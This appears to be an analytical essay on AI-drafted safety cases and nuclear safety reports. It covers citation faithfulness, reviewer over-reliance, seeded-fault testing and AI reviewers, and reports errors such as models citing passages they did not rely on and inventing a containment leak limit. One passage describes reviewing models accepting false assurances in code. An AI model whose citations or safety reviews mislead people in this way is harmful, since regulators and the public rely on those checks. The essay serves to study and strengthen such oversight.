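Similarity is a weak test of whether a document supports a claim. "The shortest flight lasted 31 minutes" and "The shortest flight lasted 14 minutes" are very similar, so a draft containing the first could pass a similarity check against a report containing the second. The check should be best at catching sentences that have no counterpart in the documents.

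A review after the run found a worse problem. One section described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the AGN-201M uses low-enriched uranium. Another left out the fuel's unusual composition, a mixture of uranium oxide and polyethylene. In both cases the software had retrieved general guidance written for other types of reactor. The guidance was genuine, and perhaps accurate for those reactors, but it didn't apply to this one. This is the same mistake as citing drone 0048's calibration record, and the similarity check would be unlikely to detect it because the wrong sentence resembles the passage it came from.

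In six cases, the model also wrote unsupported text about systems the reactor lacks, because nobody had yet set the software to skip them. The team describes two sections with factual errors, but its summary table shows four critical errors.

The team corrected the failures by changing the search instructions and redrafting nine sections, and reports that no unsupported claims remained. They could do this because they already knew what fuel the reactor uses. They would not have changed the instructions to fix a mistake about something no reviewer happened to know.

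A final scan compared numbers across sections and found three conflicts. In one, the reactor's rated power differed between two chapters because one source gave a limit from before an amendment, so the version markings had not kept every outdated number out of the draft. The scan compares numbers as text, so it would report a conflict between 500 psi and 3.45 MPa, which are the same pressure. It also can't find an error that the draft repeats consistently.

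### Citations that the model adds afterwards

A language model may write a sentence from what it learned in training and then find a source to cite for it, while readers assume that the writer consulted the source first. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually relied on. For example, a model can name the capital of Germany from its training and cite a document that happens to agree, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

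Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily such citations change. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, a question and five passages, and it answered with a citation after each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

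The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a fourth set based on web pages. Three versions of the model whose training had rewarded correct answers did about as badly, so that training hadn't taught them to cite better. Khan and Bhuyan tested only this small model and versions derived from it, and current commercial models may behave differently.

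This matters less for a safety case than it may seem. A flight-test report showing that the shortest flight lasted 31 minutes supports the claim just as strongly whether the model found it before or after writing the claim, because the report's likelihood ratio depends on the test.

But four matching words were enough to produce some of the citations, and safety files contain many documents with matching words. A company with 500 drones may have 500 calibration records that differ only in a serial number, a date and a few readings. A model that sometimes chooses sources by their wording is likely to pick the wrong record.

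Adding citations afterwards also invites selection like that caused by confirmation bias in people. Suppose the company has FT-031, in which ten summer flights all lasted at least 31 minutes, and FT-044, in which a winter flight lasted 17. A model that has already written that the battery is sufficient will look for a document that supports the claim, and will find FT-031. The link works, the version is current and the result is accurate. The reviewer would never see FT-044, because links run from claims to evidence and no claim cites it.

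A reviewer could work in the other direction by listing every test record for this type of drone and asking why the safety case leaves some of them out. A script can produce that list in seconds if the register is complete. This check would catch FT-044, but it couldn't reveal that nobody ran a winter test.

### Links that reassure without being opened

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a citation the model didn't rely on can create "a misleading facade of credibility". *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI search systems that list many sources often don't cite them in the text, and argues that this gives a false impression of validation. The study examined the systems' answers but didn't test how readers reacted, so the effect on trust is an inference.

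A reviewer may plausibly accept a claim because it has a citation, without checking that the source supports it. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers did so mostly when a model's citation seemed to support its wrong answer, and they had at least judged the citations. A reviewer who doesn't open the link has even less protection. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often safety case reviewers open the links, although a company could probably count this from its document system's access records.

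### How often citations hold up

Most recent measurements come from AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the cited web addresses worked. Across ten systems, between 5 and 18 per cent of addresses did not work, and between 3 and 13 per cent of all addresses also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, which suggests that those pages never existed. The archive is incomplete, so the split between invented and vanished pages is approximate. Systems that cited more sources were not more reliable. The one that cited the most, about 113 per question, also had the highest rate of invented addresses.

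This defect was easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that checks whether a web address works, and let three models use it to correct their own citations. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected. A drone company could get the same benefit more easily, since its register should list every document it holds.

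A working web address does not show what the page contains. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues checked whether cited sources supported the statements that cited them, and found an accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent, depending on the system. They used a model to judge this, and its judgements correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 examples).

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where citations go wrong. They studied three open-source systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to a main agent that writes the report. At each step, they compared sampled sentences with what the agent writing them had received, and counted a mistake if a sentence was unsupported or its citations were missing or incomplete.

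| System | Agent's task | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Copying extracts from one document | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summarising all the documents from one search | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Writing the final report | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Summarising one document | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Writing the final report | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Writing the final report | 92.5% |

TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model than the other two, which may explain part of its result. The automatic method matched human labels on only 76 per cent of 50 sentences, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between handling one document and combining several is large, and it appears within the same system.

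This matters when a company builds a safety case, because a safety case combines many documents. Suppose an agent summarises FT-031 as "all ten flights lasted at least 31 minutes", leaving out the warm weather. A second agent then writes the safety case from the summary and cites FT-031. The second agent reports its input accurately, but the summary has already dropped the limitation. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with extracts from the original sources, or told the main agent not to use uncited information, the share of claims with proper support rose by a modest 5 per cent.

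Links can also disappear during revision. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested AI research systems on revising their own reports. After one system reviewed its own work, 68 per cent of the reports it produced had no citations. When the request concerned only the format, 21 per cent of its reports had none. A company that asks a model to shorten its safety case should therefore rerun every link check.

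None of these percentages is an estimate for safety cases. The web is full of pages that move or contradict each other, whereas a developer's files are fewer and better controlled. But they also include many nearly identical documents, which web measurements don't capture. A link checker could remove most broken references from a safety case. The main remaining problem would be checking whether the sources support the claims, and automatic judges are still unreliable at that.

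### Who or what wrote the text

A regulator may also want to know whether a person or a model wrote the text. The detector that Ikhwantri and Marijan built looked accurate partly because most of its test cases were generated. In their summary, they report an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.94, but a detector that always answered "generated" would have scored about 0.92.

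The detector may also have learned to recognise traces of the prompt that Ikhwantri and Marijan used to have GPT-4o add links to the generated cases, as they acknowledge. They tested cases from only one family of models, and they included no drafts written by a model and edited by an engineer, which are what a regulator would most likely receive.

They present the detector as a way to select cases for closer inspection, not as a measure of quality. Even then, it could lead a regulator to give less scrutiny to a case that someone copied from last year's, and more to one in which a model carefully arranged genuine test reports.

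Recording authorship during the work is more promising than guessing it afterwards. The company could store the model's name and version, the instructions and files given to the model, and every later change. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose also recording whether an expert accepted, rejected, edited, merged or split each generated statement, with a short reason for important decisions. A regulator could then see how much of the analysis came from a model with only light editing, and how many drafts the company rejected before the one it submitted.

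The developer controls that record, so it is only as complete as the developer makes it. An engineer can paste in text from a chatbot on a private phone, and the record will show the engineer as the author. Storing the record's hash with an outside body would prevent later changes but wouldn't reveal what the developer had left out. But if a complete record shows that one engineer accepted 300 statements at two seconds each, the regulator knows that nobody opened the calibration records.

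## Getting reviewers to judge for themselves

A regulator can tell that a review failed if an engineer accepted 300 statements at two seconds each, but only after the review is over. Other measures try to change what reviewers do while they are still reading. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from volunteers and doctors, because hardly anyone has tested them on people who review safety cases.

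### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One rule requires reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the machine's. It is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Their estimates were around 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and around 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

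In an experiment from *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people made more accurate estimates when they saw the anchor after the background information than when they saw it before. On average, estimates lay 68 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came last, and 51 per cent when it came first. This supports the rule, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the effect size reported in the paper is about a third smaller than its averages imply.

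*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the rule on 199 paid online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which aim to make people think for themselves. The first asked for an answer before showing the AI's, the second made people wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button.

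| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation straight away | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those who saw its suggestion straight away, but people with no AI did much better than either group. Across all the questions, forcing did not improve people's results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion straight away and about 67 per cent of the time with forcing, so forcing also led them to reject some good advice.

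For a safety case, that trade-off would probably be worthwhile. Suppose a draft has 1,000 citations, 50 of them faulty, and forcing changes reviewers' accuracy by the same amounts. Reviewers would catch about 10 more faulty citations and wrongly query about 48 more good ones. A needless query takes an engineer a few minutes, but a missed fault could crash a drone. A company that measured only average accuracy would conclude that forcing had made its reviewers worse.

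The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong, so a company that lets reviewers choose their favourite software may end up with the program that leads them to miss the most errors.

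Trials with language models are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from images. They answered alone first, then saw a model's advice and answered again. The researchers modified the advice in one of three ways, such as adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertain passages. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at knowing when to rely on the model, and in some situations people became more confident after relying on it wrongly. The dermatologists who gave up a third of their correct answers when a model disagreed had also answered first. A large problem remained in both studies, but neither had a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped.

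Safety case review also differs from these tasks because it rarely has a single short answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that earlier research on forcing studied decisions, not text written by a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a version for professional judgements, in which the software would hide the model's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. Nobody has yet tested whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes accountants stick to a wrong first answer, and the paper treats both as possible.

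A drone reviewer could do something similar with one page of facts about the drone and its mission. Suppose the battery stores 93 watt-hours and the drone draws 180 watts in flight, so a full battery should last 31 minutes. The reviewer remembers that lithium batteries deliver less energy in the cold, and works out that losing a third of the capacity would leave less than 21 minutes for a 20-minute mission. The reviewer writes "31 minutes, but check winter flights", then opens the draft and finds nothing about winter. If the reviewer had read the draft first, they might only have checked that the 31-minute figure was correct.

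This could take an hour for a single claim, so reviewers of a large case would have to save it for the claims whose failure would do the most harm. It also requires a reviewer who knows enough about batteries to form an opinion.

### Explanations that are quick to check

The people who saw the simulated AI's suggestion straight away also saw an explanation, but when the suggestion was wrong, they still found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, many people will do neither. Their example is a reading-comprehension question, where reading the model's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

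In one study, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, they followed its wrong suggestions as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, they followed wrong suggestions less often when the AI explained them. Explanations reduced this over-reliance more when they were easier to follow.

This favours precise references in safety cases. A reviewer who reads "Endurance is adequate: see FT-031" must search the whole test report. If the reference is instead "FT-031, page 14, row 7: shortest flight 31 minutes", and that page is open alongside, the reviewer can check the statement in a minute. If a case has 400 citations and precise references cut the average check from six minutes to one, the total falls from 40 hours to less than 7. A language model can do the work of adding these references well, because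 finding the right row is tedious but confirming it is easy.

But precise references can't help with a broad claim such as "the hazard analysis is complete", and they point reviewers only to evidence the draft cites. A reviewer could make 400 quick, accurate checks without coming across FT-044, the report of the 17-minute winter flight.

### Writing the case against

Someone whose job was to argue that the drone is unsafe would look for FT-044. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in safety arguments, and recommend "counter-cases" that argue for the opposite conclusion. They also describe eliminative argumentation, in which the author starts from a negative claim, such as "the drone will run out of charge before it finishes", and tries to refute it. The author would list the ways this could happen, including a small battery, a faulty monitor,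 cold weather, ageing cells, a headwind and a heavier camera, and would then have to refute each one with evidence or accept it as a remaining risk.

Someone other than the safety case's author should write the opposing case, and they should have the full document register, which lists the tests that the safety case omits. Assigning this role also makes objecting part of someone's job, so a junior engineer doesn't have to volunteer to be the person who delays the project.

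Nobody seems to have compared safety reviews with and without an opposing case. The best evidence is a single example, the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, which took four person-months.

If someone writes an opposing case and finds nothing serious, that is also evidence, provided they would have found a real problem. Suppose a regulator is 90 per cent confident that the drone's battery is good enough, and an independent team would find nothing serious with probability 0.90 if it is and 0.40 if it is not. If the team finds nothing serious, the likelihood ratio is 2.25, and the regulator's confidence should rise to 95 per cent. If the team works for the manager who wants the drone approved, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.85. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the regulator's confidence should rise only to 91 per cent.

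A language model can write an opposing case in minutes, but that case can be hollow too. A model told to argue that the drone is unsafe will mention cold weather, ageing cells and sensor failure whether or not the drone has any of these problems. The list may remind an engineer to look for something, but its length is not evidence against the drone. A specific claim such as "FT-044 records a 17-minute flight at −5 °C" is evidence once somebody has checked it against FT-044.

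### Accountability, time and training

People work harder at checking when the result matters to them. In another of the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that over-reliance fell as the payment for right answers rose. This agrees with the older finding that accountability reduces automation errors.

Accountability is harder to arrange for safety cases, because a reviewer's mistakes may go unnoticed for years. A drone with a poorly calibrated monitor might fly for a long time before it has a low battery on a long mission. In the meantime, managers can judge reviewers only by what they can see, such as whether the forms are complete and the review finished on time, which gives reviewers a reason to be quick. Even when accountability works, reviewers will protect themselves by asking for unnecessary tests if managers blame them for accepting bad cases but never for rejecting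 good ones.

Protecting review time is simpler. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment did about as well as the other forcing designs, and reviews of automation bias have linked time pressure to greater reliance on the machine. A company can set the hours for review before the draft arrives, so that a manager doesn't shorten the review because the draft took only minutes to write. Checking 400 citations at six minutes each takes 40 hours, which uses up some of the money the company hoped to save. Protected time doesn't guarantee careful reading, but without it even a careful reviewer can't open 400 files.

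Teaching reviewers about their biases seems to help less than forcing designs do. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies indicating that this is true of doctors making diagnoses. Even after 20 hours of training on AI, the doctors in the Pakistani trial did much worse when the advice contained errors. Training reviewers how to check may still help, though. For example, an engineer who has learned that a model often cites the record for the wrong drone knows to compare serial numbers.

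Warnings can help, as they did in one of the trials with doctors. But a warning on every page, such as "AI can make mistakes", can make a reviewer more suspicious in general without helping them decide which citation to open, because it appears beside good and faulty citations alike. That may be why the disclaimers and similar changes in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* reduced over-reliance without generally improving people's choices about when to rely on the model.

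### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and note that the Act names no other psychological bias.

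Article 14 would probably not cover most of the drafting discussed here, because it applies only to high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if it has one of the listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Software that flies a drone might qualify, but a chatbot that drafts the drone's safety case is neither part of the drone nor obviously on the list. The article is still worth examining because regulators in other fields could copy it.

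Laux and Ruschemeier first object that the duty falls on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the software's design and instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the reviewers' workload, training and accountability, all of which affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together and extend the duty to deployers.

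Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. A provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and claim to have complied. They think the law should instead require measures that actually make the bias less likely, since Article 14 demands effective oversight.

Awareness is also hard to prove, because it is a state of mind. Suppose a reviewer approves a calibration record that belongs to another drone. The reviewer may have deferred to the model, been tired, or not known that the serial number mattered. A court couldn't tell which from one decision, and it would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions. They mention standardised tests for automation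 bias as a future possibility, but caution that psychologists still dispute how well existing tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour.

Even if a court could prove that a reviewer was aware of the risk of over-reliance, that would show little about how the reviewer behaves. A reviewer can sincerely agree that people trust machines too much and then accept the next 50 citations without opening them. Reviewers can also make the opposite error and reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that because the Act names only over-reliance, providers may have an incentive to encourage this, at the deployer's expense.

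### Seeded faults

A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults in a document and counting how many they find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for computer programs in the early 1970s. Similarly, airport software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. The medical researchers who deliberately corrupted a model's advice used the same idea to study doctors.

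For a safety case, the procedure could work like this:

1. An organiser outside the review team copies the safety case, plants a known number of faults in the copy and keeps a private list of them.
2. The reviewers know that the copy contains planted faults, but not how many or where. They review it as they normally would.
3. The organiser checks the reviewers' findings against the list and calculates the share of planted faults that they caught.
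4. The organiser divides the number of real faults the reviewers found by that share, which gives an estimate of how many real faults there were.
5. The developer corrects the original document, not the copy, so that no planted fault can reach the approved case. The organiser then shows the reviewers what they missed.

In a hypothetical example, the organiser plants 20 faults in the drone's safety case and the reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60 per cent. They also find 9 real faults. If they caught 60 per cent of the real faults too, there were about 15 in total (9/0.60), so about 6 remain unfound.

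With only 20 planted faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reviewers' catch rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. That puts the original number of real faults between about 11 and 25, of which between 2 and 16 remain. If the reviewers had caught 60 of 100 planted faults, the interval would run from about 50 to 70 per cent, and between 4 and 9 real faults would remain. These ranges leave out luck in which real faults the reviewers found, so the true uncertainty is larger.

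The estimate also depends on the planted faults resembling the real ones. An organiser in a hurry might plant 20 invented report numbers, which reviewers can catch by searching the register. The real faults, however, are mostly genuine records for the wrong drone. If the reviewers caught only 30 per cent of the real faults, there were 30 in total and 21 remain.

Planting several kinds of fault helps with this. The next table continues the constructed example and lists four planted faults for each of the five defects that models introduce.

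| Kind of fault | Planted | Planted faults caught | Real faults found | Estimated real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented artefact | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Misreported result | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Evidence out of scope or out of date | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Empty box | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Generic breakdown of hazards | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 9 | 19 |

The estimate rises from 15 to 19 real faults, and 6 of the 10 that remain are citations of out-of-scope or out-of-date evidence. Four planted faults of each kind are far too few for a reliable figure, since catching one more planted out-of-scope fault would cut the estimate for that kind from 8 to 4. But the table would still give the company a good reason to recheck its serial numbers.

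Omissions are harder to plant. The organiser can delete the branch about the battery monitor and see whether anyone asks for it, but can only delete something that somebody has already thought of. If nobody at the company knows that cold weather matters, the test won't cover it, and the reviewers could score 20 out of 20 on a case that leaves it out.

The procedure takes up reviewers' time. If they spend 20 minutes investigating and writing up each planted fault they catch, 12 catches take four hours. Some reviewers may resent the test, and some may learn the organiser's habits and hunt for planted faults instead of real ones. But people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, so planted faults may keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance. They also make accountability practical, since reviewers learn within days how well they did. And they produce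 a series of decisions with known right answers, which Laux and Ruschemeier found missing from the law. A regulator could ask for the results along with the safety case.

### A second model as reviewer

A company could also have another language model review the draft, at almost no cost. Yu and colleagues tested this on four human-written safety and security cases in GSN, for systems including an infusion pump and an instant-messaging server. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed each case for clarity, notation, completeness of explanation and weaknesses in the argument. The researchers used three prompt styles and ran each five times, and one of them rated all 960 reviews.

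The models were fairly good at checking the notation. In one review, GPT-4.1 found all five labels that the infusion-pump case used for more than one box. DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed the same gap but wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion also had no support, although it had further claims and evidence beneath it. The two claims shared a label, which seems to have caused the error.

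An engineer could dismiss the invented gap by looking at the diagram. Overlooking a claim that has no support is a worse mistake, and every model sometimes made it. The models also flagged documents that the case cited but that nobody had given them, so many of their comments on completeness were useless to someone who had the files. A model reviewing the drone's case would need the flight-test report and calibration record in its input.

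The four models' scores for the cases agreed no better than chance would predict. That result is less damning than it looks, because most of the scores were middling and the agreement statistic is unreliable when scores vary little. A larger weakness of the study is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the faults in each case. They could rate how informative, accurate and useful the reviews seemed, but they couldn't calculate what share of the faults the models found. Planting faults in the cases would have given them that list. Newer models may well do better on the same cases, and planted faults could be used to measure by how much.

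A model reviewer also needs some independence from the text it reviews. Liu and Gao found that models checking code accepted false assurances much more readily than false alarms, and they tried several ways to correct this. Their best instruction, which told the model to treat each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain did not replicate on new ones.

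A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code separately, then judged the code with the refuted notes in view. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. The equivalent for the drone would be to give the model one sentence and one file at a time, ask whether CR-012 concerns the monitor in drone 0047, and leave out the surrounding argument that the battery is safe.

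In a small preliminary test, Liu and Gao also found that a checklist made a model's judgments worse. The model judged 30 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. It got 10 pairs right without help but only five or six with a checklist, because it declared more functions safe once it had dealt with the points on the list. A model that works through a list of battery hazards could likewise declare a battery safe despite a hazard that isn't on the list.

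### Errors that author and reviewer share

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The same is true of backup components in engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an independently developed backup makes a system more reliable, but they warn that engineers can't assume the backup and the main component will fail independently, or easily work out how much the backup helps.

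Two reviewers who each catch 60 of a draft's 100 faults will catch 84 between them if their misses are independent. But if 50 of the faults are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 30 per cent of the subtle ones, each still catches 60 faults, but together they catch about 75. Both miss 24 or 25 of the subtle faults. If a safety case reports only "two independent reviews", the regulator can't tell which of these situations applies.

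A reviewing model may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the draft, as well as the same difficulty with subtle faults. If the drafting model left out cold weather because the manuals it learned from rarely mention it, a reviewing model that learned from the same manuals is likely to overlook it too. The overlap is greatest when one model does both jobs, since a weakness that led it to write a sentence may also lead it to approve the sentence. Choosing a model from another company should reduce the overlap, but companies train their models on much of the same public text. Bloomfield asked models from two companies for doubts, and both missed the one he thought most important.

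Reviewers can also come to share errors by seeing each other's work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* finds that earlier scores compromise a model's independence as a judge, much as the wheel of fortune influenced people. The rule about deciding first therefore applies to models too. The second model should see the draft and the evidence, but not the first model's verdict or the name of the engineer who has approved the draft.

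Planted faults can measure the overlap. Suppose a person and a model separately review the drone case with its 20 planted faults, and each catches 12. If their misses were independent, they would catch about 17 between them. If together they catch only 13, the model found just one fault the person missed, and the company would probably do better to spend its money on an engineer who has flown drones in winter.

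## Machine-drafted safety documents in nuclear licensing

Companies and government laboratories in the United States have begun using AI to draft nuclear safety documents that a regulator may read. In October 2026 Bill Gates toured the reactor that his company TerraPower is building in Wyoming, and said that AI, used carefully, makes paperwork such as permit applications more efficient. *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026) also quotes Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, who thinks AI can get an expert "between 70 and 90%" of the way there. He adds that the expert must examine the result and remains responsible for it. Even an expert who knows that a fifth of a draft is wrong has to check all of it to find the errors.

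The documents are safety analysis reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. The Department of Energy authorises demonstration reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones. A developer who tests a reactor under the Department's authorisation and then wants to sell it has to rewrite the report for the NRC.

### A 208-page chapter in a day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had used Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, for this conversion. The input was a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, a hypothetical design from the Department's reactor programme. Gordian generated a 208-page document in one day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks. One expert then checked the document for accuracy, consistency and missing information, and the Department reported that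 the document had "quality, rigor, and depth".

The document was chapter 5 of a licence application, according to *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026). Experts had written the preliminary analysis and the two other safety documents that Gordian drew on. They also wrote "skill modules", instructions that told Gordian to state only what it could cite, matched one agency's requirements to the other's, and included routines for Gordian to check its own work. The expert reviewer found the chapter "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", that is, a first version.

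Comparing one day with four to six weeks overstates the time the tool saves, because the day covers only generation. It excludes the time experts spent writing the reusable modules and the time needed to review and correct the chapter.

Even with a thorough check, the time saved might be large. If each page makes 10 checkable statements, or 2,080 in all, and comparing each with its source takes three minutes, one person would finish in 104 hours, or less than three weeks. A team of three working for four weeks uses twelve person-weeks. This kind of check suits conversion because nearly every statement should have a counterpart in a document that experts have already written.

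A week after the Department described Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred", a spokesperson acknowledged that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750 °C and the fuel stays intact up to 900 °C (the figures are invented). If a draft gives 900 °C as the top of the normal range, an operator could follow it and have no margin left when a pump fails. A script that checked whether the draft's numbers appeared in the cited source would find nothing wrong, because 900 °C does appear there as the safety limit.

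The spokesperson also pointed out that the chapter was incomplete because preliminary analyses are incomplete, which is a fair defence. The Department says Gordian identified the missing information "comprehensively", but it has not published a count of the gaps, so readers have nothing to compare Gordian's list with.

The Department plans to add a reviewing agent, another AI program that will compare generated documents with NRC guidance to confirm that they are ready to submit, and a scoring rubric that will give Gordian's performance a "confidence grade". The Department also wants to try the tool on approved safety analyses from willing developers and, in the longer term, to have it generate preliminary safety analyses.

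### One chapter for a hypothetical reactor

Idaho National Laboratory has published much more about a similar test it ran with a different tool. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used the tool to generate one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, the one that describes the plant in general terms and gives an overview of its safety case. The plant was the same kind of hypothetical gas-cooled reactor, imagined as running inside a real test building at the laboratory.

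They used unreleased Microsoft software in which several AI agents research, write and review each section. They gave it design descriptions, engineering calculations and hazard evaluations, and connected it to the laboratory's project database so it could look up current design requirements. Because they worked in the government's secure cloud, they could only use GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

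To see how much using an old model had affected the output, they gave the same prompt for one section to two newer chatbots. They scored all three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

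The worst error was in the leak limit for the containment, the sealed building that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. The design document allows it to leak at most 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. Both chatbots gave this number, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which appears in no source document. A building that leaked 9,000 would pass a test against the drafted limit despite exceeding the real one.

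ChatGPT's draft did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. It still scored 5 for factual correctness, because an omission is not a false statement. It scored 3 for completeness, which the scale defines as meeting minimum expectations. Claude's draft described the system in detail and cited a document and section for each technical fact. Three drafts of one section are a small sample, but the gap between the old model and the newer ones is plausible. The laboratory expects to move to GPT-5.1.

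### Settings that change what the draft leaves out

The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, so the model sees only the chunks of the source documents that a search picks out. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied five settings of this search, one at a time, and each time regenerated the same section on the plant's major structures, from the reactor building to the cooling towers.

Without overlap between neighbouring chunks, the draft covered the reactor building well but did not reliably cover the cooling and containment structures. When the team included passages that matched the query only loosely, the draft added features such as a secondary control centre, which many nuclear plants have but these documents did not clearly support. When the team included only near-perfect matches, the draft omitted real details such as the wind and snow loads. A user who saw only one draft would have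 no reason to suspect that a setting had removed a topic.

The evidence for any single setting is weak, because the team repeated only one of the five tests, three times per setting.

They also listed one configuration's placeholder, "[DETAIL: Dimensions to be confirmed from ECAR-7264]", as a sign of lower quality. It would be a fault in a finished document, but in a draft it shows an engineer which file to open. The Idaho pilot that drafted 47 sections for a research reactor inserted such markers deliberately.

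### What the experts found, and what nobody counted

Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter and found that it described emergency core cooling systems and chemical control with boric acid, which water-cooled reactors dissolve in their coolant to absorb neutrons. The gas-cooled design relies on neither. The chapter also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the test building can host at most 20, and it still contained instructions from the prompts and fragments of the agents' conversations.

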